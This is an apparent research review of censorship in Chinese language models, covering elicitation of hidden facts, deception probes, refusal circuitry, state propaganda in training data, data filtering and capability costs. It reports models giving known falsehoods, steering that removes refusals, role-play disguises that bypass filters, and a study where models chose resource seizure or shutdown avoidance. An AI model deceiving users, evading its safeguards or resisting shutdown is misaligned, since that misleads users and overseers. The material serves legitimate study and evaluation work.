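The result for Qwen3-VL-8B is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. Across ten pooled answers to each question, the original model supplied about 26% of the reference facts and the fine-tuned model supplied 73%. The honesty examples contained none of those facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. The facts probably did not come from a Western model either, since examples written by the censored models generally worked better than examples from Western ones. Qwen3-32B had fewer hidden facts to uncover. Without fine-tuning, it supplied 69% of the reference facts over ten answers, while contradicting another 22%.

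Honesty fine-tuning did more to add facts than to remove falsehoods. The share of Qwen3-32B's answers that contradicted a fact fell by less than four percentage points, which is close to the margin of error. An answer that mentions more facts has more chances to get one wrong.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from training on honesty in particular. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions and replies, also made the models more truthful, though less so. Fine-tuning on the same instructions with replies from DeepSeek made them less truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that further fine-tuning may undo some of the censorship training, whatever the examples are about. That would weaken the case for honesty training as a remedy, but not the evidence that the models know the facts, because ordinary chat examples don't teach a model about Xinjiang.

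Changing the prompt was enough to bring out most of the missing facts from two of the three larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5. A second prompting method raised the score of the third, Qwen3.5, to 75.6. With that method, 5.6% of R1's answers contradicted a fact, close to the 3.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3.5. No method eliminated false answers from any model. The remaining false answers could come from remaining censorship, gaps in the model's knowledge, or the ordinary tendency of language models to make things up.

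A post summarising *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that some models have also learned which subjects China censors. After the researchers bypassed the censorship, R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often went on to write more questions about censored subjects, each with an official answer and a factual one. On Xinjiang, R1 gave the official answer that vocational centres help people find work, and the factual answer that China has detained over a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. The prompt had suggested the paired format, but R1 supplied the subjects and the facts. The post also reports that three Chinese model families, GLM, MiMo and Kimi, scored well without any intervention.

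### Recognising false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also gave the two Qwen3 models their own answers to check, presenting them as another model's work. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of the untruthful answers and 8% of the truthful ones, while Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 96% and 29%, respectively. GPT-4.1 mini did only moderately better on the same answers, even though it was the source of the reference facts.

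The models did worse when asked in a follow-up question whether their last response had been inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B now flagged 27% of its truthful answers. Qwen3-VL-8B reported a problem in 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones, which is worse than guessing. The smaller model could therefore recognise a false answer when prompted as a critic, but not when asked about the answer as its own.

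These rates exclude answers on which the measures of truthfulness disagreed. An answer could also count as untruthful if it omitted most of the facts but contradicted none. And a model might flag an answer because it resembles an official statement, without knowing what the statement gets wrong.

Casademunt and colleagues trained probes to detect deception from a model's internal state. They used pairs of conversations in which the assistant makes the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. Because the statement is identical, the probe cannot learn to detect official phrasing. On the political answers, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 69% of the untruthful answers and 3% of the truthful ones. So when the model gave false political answers, its internal state was often like the one it enters when instructed to give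 false information. The probe for Qwen3-32B was much less reliable, flagging 43% of the truthful answers.

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tried more powerful probes on newer models. They trained the probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier. They then applied the probes to the answers that five sizes of Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave to Casademunt's 90 questions.

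Each probe was judged by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All four types of probe reached 0.98 or more on every model with at least 9 billion parameters, but only 0.61 to 0.80 on the smallest model, which has 2 billion. The smallest model may often not have known that its answers were false. But the probes also did much worse on small models in tests unrelated to politics, so they may have failed to detect knowledge the model had.

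These near-perfect scores cover only the clearest cases. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers rated above 90 or below 10. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, in addition to all refusals. Only 3.7% of the largest Qwen3.5 model's answers were clearly false by this standard, whereas Casademunt and colleagues found that 43.8% of the same model's answers contradicted at least one reference fact. Many steered answers probably fall between the two cutoffs, among answers that mix true statements, omissions and slant. The probes are designed to detect statements that a model represents as false, not answers that mislead by selecting true facts.

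Another weakness in the sample is that the truthful answers came from between 2 and 22 questions, depending on the model, so a probe might have partly distinguished between questions instead of between truth and falsehood. This is less likely because the probes were trained on unrelated material, but it is still possible.

Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully also worked well. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "yes" and "no". This separated false from truthful answers perfectly for Kimi K3, and with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96 for the Qwen3.5 models.

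### Recognising a subject and deciding how to answer

Frank's experiments concern an earlier step, in which a model recognises that a subject is sensitive. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, he argues that this recognition is separate from what he calls routing, in which a learned policy selects a refusal, an official account or a factual answer.

Probes easily find signs that a model recognizes politically sensitive prompts, but these signs are easy to overinterpret. In all nine models, a probe perfectly separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls. But in Qwen3-8B, a probe was just as good at separating prompts about food from prompts about technology, and at reproducing labels that Frank had assigned at random. With thousands of internal measurements and only 48 prompts, a probe can almost always find some pattern that fits the labels.

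A harder test is to train the probe on five political subjects and try it on a sixth. At the best point inside each of eight models, the probe was right 94% to 100% of the time, compared with about 50% for random labels. The eight models therefore have some general representation of political sensitivity. They include both Qwen2.5, which nearly always gave the party line in Chinese, and GLM-4, which was mostly accurate, so recognizing a sensitive subject does not by itself determine how a model answers. Recognition also doesn't show that a model knows the facts, because a model could represent a subject as sensitive without knowing what happened.

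To test whether this representation affects the answers, Frank estimated the part of a model's internal activity that distinguishes sensitive questions from ordinary ones, and suppressed it while the model replied. Refusals stopped in every model he tried. Suppressing unrelated signals, such as one for formality, changed refusal rates by at most eight percentage points.

Frank concludes that three of the four models in his main comparison (GLM-4-9B, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini) answer correctly once the signal is gone. His figures support this only weakly. Fully accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32 (46.9% to 53.1%), and answers that were at least partly factual rose from 20 to 24. A large gain was unlikely because GLM-4 was mostly accurate to begin with and Phi-4-mini has no Chinese controls to remove.

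Suppressing the signal in the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, left only 1% of its answers accurate. The model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's short-lived invitation in the 1950s to criticise the party. Frank reports that 72% of the answers contained wrong events or dates. His breakdown of 96 answers gives 39% with the wrong event and 20% with the wrong date, so the 72% seems to include another 14% that lost the subject altogether.

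Frank's explanation is that in Qwen3-8B the signal for political sensitivity also carries information about the event, so suppressing the signal removes that information too. Some of the damage may come from the strength of the intervention. He tried several strengths, the highest of which made the model less coherent, and 19% of the answers were garbled. Neither explanation implies that the original model lacked the facts.

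Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, then looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn recognition into refusal. The model processes text in layers, which contain 1,152 attention heads in total. These heads carry information from one word to another. The signal for a sensitive subject forms in layers 15 and 16. A head in layer 17 then focuses on the sensitive word, and later heads strengthen a signal towards refusal. Disabling the layer-17 head weakened five of the six later heads he tested.

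Frank found a similar sequence in Phi-4-mini and in Google's Gemma-2-2B, where he also studied refusals of harmful requests. But disabling the corresponding attention head in Phi-4-mini prevented none of 30 refusals, while intervening on 26 heads at once reduced them to 18. The policy for refusing is at least partly separate from recognition, but it does not depend on a single component.

### A feature for government alignment

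A different method gave better results on Qwen3-8B. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using a crosscoder, a program that breaks the internal activity of two models into features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The paper's version reserves some features for one model alone, which makes differences between the two models easier to find.

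One feature found only in Qwen appeared to control alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen ordinarily refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers turned the feature up and gave a more truthful answer when they turned it down. Across 30 prompts scored by a judge model, adjusting the feature changed how closely Qwen followed party narratives while its answers stayed coherent. The same intervention had almost no effect on Llama.

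Turning down a feature adds no information about 1989 to the model, so the truthful answer must come from information it already had. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain the wrong events in Frank's experiment. But the judge model rated party alignment and coherence, not factual accuracy, so the study doesn't measure Qwen's factual knowledge.

The general party-alignment feature appeared every time the researchers trained a crosscoder on these two models. They found a similar one in a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Narrower features, for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and criticism of Chinese lending abroad, appeared in only some runs. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, and turning it up made the model assert American superiority. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where these features came from. A company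 might have trained a feature deliberately, or the model might have picked it up from ordinary text.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some evidence on where the difference comes from in an earlier model, Qwen2.5. The researchers took the version of the model that had not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant and adjusted it until its internal activity matched the assistant's on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects, but not to politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such gap. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how Qwen2.5 handles these subjects in particular, which is consistent with the model learning the facts in pre-training and learning to withhold them later. However, a difference in activity alone doesn't show which facts the model had learned.

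### Is a censored answer a lie?

Judging by the probes, the clearest false answers from the larger Qwen3.5 models are probably dishonest. Calling them lies usually also implies an intention to make somebody believe a falsehood.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot has no voice of its own and only plays characters, so, strictly speaking, it cannot assert a falsehood in good faith or deliberately deceive a user. But it can play a truthful character while having the wrong information, or a deceptive one while having the right information. On this view, the developers of a censored model have trained it to play something like a government spokesman. Some of Casademunt's results fit this account. Having a model write as a different character was one of the most effective ways to get the facts, and Qwen3-VL-8B recognised its false answers as false only when it did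 not have to reply as their author.

Even when a model is playing a role, what it says can conflict with what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined models playing historical figures. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA, but its internal representation of what is true does not change substantially. Deeper training in a character began to shift that representation, most clearly in the larger model tested. If political censorship works like an ordinary role, a model will repeat the official account while still representing it as false, as the probes on Qwen3.5 suggest. If the training goes deeper, the model may come to represent the official account as true, and its false answers would then be honest mistakes.

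Actors also say false things without lying, because the audience knows the play is fiction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use this comparison in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* to question experiments in which a model deceives somebody inside an invented story. It is a weaker defence for censored chatbots, since someone who asks about the camps in Xinjiang has no reason to expect a performance.

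A more serious difficulty is that training can produce misleading behaviour without any plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues compare an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model may have learned to give the official account whenever certain subjects come up, much as the opossum reacts to a threat. To show that it behaves more like the poker player, researchers would have to vary what the listener seems to believe and see whether the answer changes to suit. Ozerov found that answers depend on the country where a company is supposedly using the model, which is a small step towards such a test. But a model could also have learned a fixed reaction to country names.

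Smith and colleagues see similar problems with the more modest claim that a model says things it knows are false. A model that states a fact in one setting may not represent it as true in another. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept to that identity so firmly that they thought its belief about itself had probably changed. Similarly, a model that acknowledges the Xinjiang camps in French and denies them in Chinese might represent different things as true in the two languages.

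The probe results partly answer this objection, because the probes read a model's activity just after the false answer, in the same conversation. But they do not reveal a motive, so "known falsehood" describes the clearest false answers from the larger Qwen3.5 models better than "lie" does. "Known falsehood" does not fit open refusals, or answers that a model invented because it lacked the facts.

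## What does filtering the training data cost?

Training data can lack political facts because a developer deleted documents from the corpus, as the Chinese standard requires. It can also lack them because a government blocked websites, deleted posts and filled the web with its own articles before any developer collected the text. Filtering by a developer affects only that developer's own models, while state control of the web can affect anyone who trains on it. Researchers have studied the effects of state control much more directly than those of filtering.

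### Text that a state has already shaped

Research on this problem started with encyclopedias. China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, and people there are more likely to use Baidu Baike, a domestic alternative. In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu reviews edits before publishing them, and on pages about leaders and politics it accepts only government outlets such as Xinhua as sources. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) found no Baidu Baike page on the June 1989 killings and got an error message when they tried to create one.

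Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings made from Baidu Baike and Wikipedia. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers (300 in this case), calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They measured whether the words for a concept were closer to words for stability and prosperity or to words for chaos and decline. Democracy, freedom and protest were closer to chaos in the Baidu Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones, and the Communist Party was closer to stability.

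Yang and Roberts then used each set of embeddings to build programs that label news headlines as positive or negative, and tested them on thousands of headlines containing politically charged words. The best type of program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. So using the censored encyclopedia didn't reduce overall accuracy, perhaps because it is much bigger. But the errors followed a political pattern. The programs using Baidu's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively, and headlines about people the party admires more positively. One gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. Yang and Roberts could not isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also differ in other ways.

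They later joined a larger team that looked for state propaganda in the training data of language models (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *State media control influences large language models*). The team collected about 730,000 news articles. Newspapers had published most of them from government scripts, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. The team then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web crawls, for text that overlapped with these articles. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a third source. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

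Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked official sites to exclude propaganda would therefore miss most of it.

To see how this text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued pre-training Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all of them the same fine-tuning in English and asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers that a judge model rated more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered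 that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

This is a paired comparison, but it tests adding political text, not removing it. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, because Llama was trained on the propaganda at the end of its pre-training, and later training data tends to influence models more. The experiment measured how favourable the answers were, but not how accurate they were or whether the model became worse at other tasks.

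### Why American models are affected too

American companies also train their models on text from the web, and that text probably includes Chinese state media. Waight and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common on the Chinese web in general.

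The team also asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that graders could not tell the original language. Nine research assistants chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable in 75% of comparisons about China, but in only 53% of comparisons about other subjects. When a model judged the answers instead, it chose the Chinese answer in 84% of comparisons about China for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in the newest models available when they published.

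Chinese text might be favourable to China for reasons other than state control, such as patriotism. The team therefore examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. For countries with less press freedom, models described the government more favourably in the national language than in English. For those with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern did not hold for questions about the United States or China, so these languages do not simply make models more positive about every government. The result is still a correlation, because countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many other ways.

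The mix of state media in web data is also changing. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another open training corpus, for pages from state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The most recent jump, from about 60%, happened mainly because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages for such corpora. The size of the increase depends partly on how the team classified outlets. It applied 2025 ratings to every year; with 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

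State media from all countries made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so a model has plenty of other English text to learn from. In Uyghur the share was 17.8%. That includes outlets funded by the United States, so not all of it is Chinese propaganda.

Li and colleagues put the share in Chinese at 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two figures are compatible because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. Known government or news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents, or about 0.2% of the Chinese corpus.

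The text available on the web cannot fully explain how Chinese models behave. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their prompts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that DeepSeek's bias on Taiwan was 40 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese, whereas a slanted Chinese corpus should produce more bias in Chinese. The paper suggests that DeepSeek may have deliberately trained the model to promote China's position to foreigners, but describes this as speculation.

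### Deleting a subject from the corpus

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the same model trained with and without political text. The closest evidence comes from AI safety researchers who removed other subjects from the data before pre-training.

Deleting a subject doesn't have to shrink the corpus much. Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, and 0.1% of them, or one million, discuss June 1989. A filter that finds 99% of them removes less than a thousandth of the corpus, which the developer can easily replace with other text. But the model now has 10,000 documents about June 1989 to learn from instead of a million. It may lose nearly all its knowledge of the subject without getting noticeably worse at anything else. However, the 10,000 documents may also be enough to teach it the main facts, which could be one reason censored Chinese models still know so much.

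In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. They kept the total amount of training the same, so any difference between the filtered and unfiltered models would come from the content of the text rather than its quantity.

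The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the deleted subject when they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others. On multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess, they still beat chance, but by less than they would have without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on tests that included common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects.

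A user would find this kind of ignorance hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, whereas Casademunt and colleagues recovered many censored facts from Chinese models just by changing the prompt. But the filtered models could still answer questions when given a passage that contained the answer, so a web search could supply the missing facts.

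In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) deleted text about AI systems, including science fiction about evil machines. Their models were the same size. The filter removed 9.30% of the pre-training data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage that used better text. After identical fine-tuning, the models scored as follows on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Ability | Unfiltered | Filtered |
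|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Factual recall in academic subjects | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| ARC Easy | Reasoning | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| PIQA | Reasoning about physical situations | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| CUTE | Handling individual characters | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Half the total loss came from CUTE, which tests skills such as spelling. There is no obvious reason why training on less text about AI would make a model worse at spelling. The team did not have the budget to train each version several times, so the drop may be due to chance.

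Filtering did change how the models behaved as AI assistants. Before fine-tuning, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in invented scenarios, such as seizing resources or avoiding shutdown, 45% of the time, and the filtered model did so 31% of the time. Another version, trained on all the original text plus invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, did so only 9% of the time. Those documents made up about 1% of its training data. If political attitudes work the same way, a government could influence models more by publishing its own account than by deleting other people's.

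O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise facts than on general tendencies. A precise fact appears in few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can develop from many kinds of text. By this reasoning, a political filter could remove the names and dates of a massacre but not a model's general readiness to criticise governments. A developer who also wanted to change that readiness would need fine-tuning.

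*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a much more drastic filter. Its 7.24-billion-parameter model was trained only on text written up to 1913, before the People's Republic of China existed, yet it performs competitively on general benchmarks. A model can evidently learn general language skills without reading about any particular event in modern politics.

All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the effects of filtering may change with size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that language models can do best with no filtering at all, so discarding even poor text may make a model worse. That paper is about filtering for quality, not political content. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that filtering became more effective at removing knowledge of a subject as models grew, up to 7 billion parameters. It also warns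 that much larger models might learn the subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

### What else a political filter removes

Critics of political filtering argue that it would damage a model's knowledge of history, law, economics and journalism, because writing on these subjects uses the same words as writing on the forbidden ones. The arithmetic supports them. If the filter for June 1989 also wrongly deleted 1% of the other 999 million documents, it would remove about ten million acceptable documents and fewer than a million forbidden ones, so roughly 90% of the deleted documents would be acceptable. Most of the wrongly deleted documents would probably cover related material, such as biographies of Chinese leaders, court reports and histories of Hong Kong.

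Filtering by keywords alone can remove many acceptable documents. In the later training stage, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter alone removed 9.36% of the documents. When a trained classifier checked the flagged documents, it judged almost half of them acceptable, and the share removed fell to 4.96%. Classifiers make mistakes too, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling so much text accurately as a critical difficulty. It is still unclear how much these mistakes harm a model. *DETER* (2026), which filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, warns that removing wrongly flagged documents also removes useful knowledge, but it did not systematically vary the accuracy of its classifier.

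Political text is especially hard to label. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used two language models to find documents with a left-wing or right-wing slant. On a test set of American news articles, their method found only 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. They point out that a description of a country's tax system may count as plain information, but it becomes political if the focus shifts slightly to the system's inefficiencies. A Chinese developer trying to remove text that "harms the national image" faces the same problem, and the safest choice is to delete both the neutral description and the critical one.

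Ceron and colleagues classified an average of 5.4% of the documents in four mostly English pre-training corpora as politically slanted, after excluding collections of code and mathematics. Deleting all of them would remove less text than the filters for biology and AI did, so losing that much text would probably do little damage by itself. But the 5.4% excludes neutral text about politics, which could include a plain factual account of June 1989. A filter broad enough to catch such accounts would delete more. The Chinese rule that excludes a whole source if too much of it fails would remove even more.

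General benchmarks could easily miss the damage. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a drop of 20 percentage points in one of them would lower an equally weighted average by only about 0.35 points. Many gaps would not affect the score at all. For example, a model can pass a test of American law without knowing how Chinese courts treat dissidents. The stable averages in the biology and AI experiments therefore don't rule out serious losses in neighbouring subjects. Measuring the damage from a political filter would require testing filtered and unfiltered models on modern Chinese history, constitutional law, economic policy and journalism.

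*Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models*, a 2024 work of opinion, compares censorship before training to the book burnings of China's first emperor and argues that such censorship could completely destroy a model's intellectual capacity. The filtering experiments contradict this, at least for deletions of less than a tenth of the corpus.

The same work argues more plausibly that a model trained without objectionable material may be unable to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. A similar weakness would be a problem for Chinese developers, whose models must refuse forbidden political questions while answering permitted ones. A model that had never read about June 1989 might not recognise an indirect question about it. Developers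 therefore have a practical reason to leave some forbidden material in the training data and control the answers through fine-tuning.

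## Do the controls lower general capability?

Some critics of Chinese policy expect political control to hold back AI technology as a whole. An August 2026 article on the policy website East Asia Forum calls this effect a "stability tax". According to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), the article argues that generative AI is valuable because it uses language in an open-ended way, which is what the Chinese government wants to control. On this view, the technology will inevitably be held back as long as political control comes first.

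Most of the evidence in the summary concerns harms other than lower general capability. Pan and Xu's results cover political questions, and Australia, Taiwan and Italy barred DeepSeek from government systems. Downloads of DeepSeek's app also fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of about 59% at an annual rate. Distrust may have driven users away, but so may better rivals or the end of the initial excitement. IANS reports that DeepSeek's R1 outperformed its Western competitors on mathematics and coding. The evidence is therefore stronger for commercial harm than for a loss of general capability.

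ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that censorship has not stopped DeepSeek and other Chinese companies from building models that compete worldwide. When Baidu's Ernie Bot launched and flopped in 2023, observers thought censorship was almost certain to keep Chinese models from competing with Western ones.

This success refutes the prediction of 2023, but the controls may still have lowered capability. China Media Project describes DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, as both an improved model and the company's most strictly controlled version to date. It was strong enough for one analysis firm to rank China first in open models. Any loss from the controls was smaller than the gains from DeepSeek's other changes.

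### The gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models depend on which models are compared. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or overtaken their global counterparts. Kynge (2026), in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, describes them as still catching up with American rivals. The leading American models are closed, so the best open-weight model can be Chinese and still trail them.

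The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that tests models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* explains that this put V4 Pro at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In July, CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that it was also behind the leading American models. Both CAISI and DeepSeek have a stake in how Chinese and American models compare, though CAISI at least did its own testing.

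The gap varies by subject. V4 Pro nearly matched the top American models in mathematics but was further behind in software development, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. If the controls greatly reduced capability in every subject, V4 Pro should have done worse in mathematics too. Its mathematics results are some evidence against such a general effect, although DeepSeek may have compensated by putting extra effort into mathematics.

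There is no way to tell how much of the eight-month gap comes from censorship. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, which can leave them with less computing power for training. TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek tried to build its R2 model on Huawei's chips, ran into technical problems and had to return to Nvidia's. If that delayed DeepSeek by several months, the delay would look the same in CAISI's figures as one caused by censorship. Training data and engineering also differ between companies. Distillation could have the opposite effect, since a developer that trains its model on the outputs of a stronger American model may improve it enough to hide a loss from the controls.

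### Adding controls to a finished model

Comparing two versions of one model avoids most of these problems. Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for mathematics and coding, so training it to refuse some questions can impair other skills. This is the usual explanation for an alignment tax. Reasoning models such as R1 may be especially vulnerable because they solve hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and training on many short refusals could teach them to stop too soon.

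Developers can reduce the loss of capability by choosing training examples carefully. *RealSafe-R1* reports that earlier safety training often weakened models' reasoning. Its researchers had DeepSeek's R1 write 15,000 examples in which it reasoned about a request and refused if the request was harmful. They used these to train smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The smaller models kept their reasoning ability, which the researchers attribute to the examples' similarity to text the models already produced. The training dealt with malicious requests, not politics, but a developer could use the same method to teach political refusals.

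China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, tested training that included politics. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the full R1 and six distilled models on about 50,000 examples. Some examples taught the models to handle risky content, and others were ordinary reasoning examples meant to protect their abilities. The safety benchmark covered 31 categories of risk. The full R1 improved most at recognising incitement to separatism, with accuracy rising by 72 percentage points.

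| Test | Subject | Largest loss (points) | Best result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −3.1 | +1.1 |
| GPQA | Biology, physics and chemistry | −1.8 | +5.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | −4.1 | −0.3 |

The results for mathematics and science are mixed, but all seven models got worse at coding. If the training had no effect and each model's score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all seven falling would be 1 in 128. That calculation assumes the results are independent, which they are not, because the models were trained on the same examples and answered the same questions. Still, the training most likely caused a small loss in coding ability. It is unknown how much of that loss came from the political examples.

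A stricter control might lower general capability more. After the training, China Unicom's models refused 69% of the benchmark's risky questions, up from 61%. The Chinese standard requires a 95% refusal rate on its own bank of forbidden questions. The two sets of questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the trained models still didn't refuse many risky questions.

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a more heavily controlled version of R1. (China Unicom uses the same name for its own model.) According to Huawei's figures, given in a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" at blocking common harmful content, which Huawei defined to include politically sensitive material, toxic speech and incitement to crime. Its success rate fell to 40% when testers disguised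 their requests with role-play, invented scenarios or codes. Huawei put the loss of performance at less than 1%. *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025* (The AI Track, 2025) identifies the performance tests as MMLU, GSM8K and CEVAL.

These tests cover academic knowledge and school mathematics but not coding, so they could have missed the kind of loss that China Unicom found. Huawei also had reasons to report good results, because it had trained the model on 1,000 of its own Ascend chips and announced it around its annual conference, where it was promoting those chips. And the small loss in capability applies to a control that people could often evade. A version that also blocked disguised requests would need to recognise forbidden subjects in stories and codes, which could make it refuse more harmless requests.

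Both projects started with R1, which already had political controls. They therefore measured how much adding further controls lowered the model's capability, not the combined effect of all its controls.

### Taking the controls out of R1

Two American companies have tried to remove political content controls. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, released a version of R1 called R1 1776 in early 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and a classifier found 40,000 prompts related to them. For each prompt, Perplexity produced a factual answer with a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style, then fine-tuned R1 on the results.

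On 1,000 test prompts, the original R1 censored about 85% of its answers and R1 1776 censored none, according to an unspecified mix of human and AI judges. The two versions scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on MMLU, MATH-500 and DROP, a reading comprehension test. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, where R1 scored 80.96% and R1 1776 scored 79.8%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about a third of one problem, averaged over repeated attempts.

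R1 1776 did not score higher than R1, as it should have if R1's political fine-tuning had suppressed some general ability that further training could easily restore. But Perplexity chose which tests to report, and it wanted to show that its changes hadn't harmed R1.

Microsoft later reported harm to R1 1776 that had not appeared in Perplexity's published tests. Microsoft had made its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, by fine-tuning it on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 on safety and refusing harmful requests. In its description of the model, Microsoft reports that MAI-DS-R1 performs on par with R1 on general tests, and that R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on school mathematics problems in Chinese. Microsoft had an interest in finding weaknesses in R1 1776 because it was promoting a competing product. But the result is plausible, because training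 on answers about Chinese politics could well change how a model reasons in Chinese.

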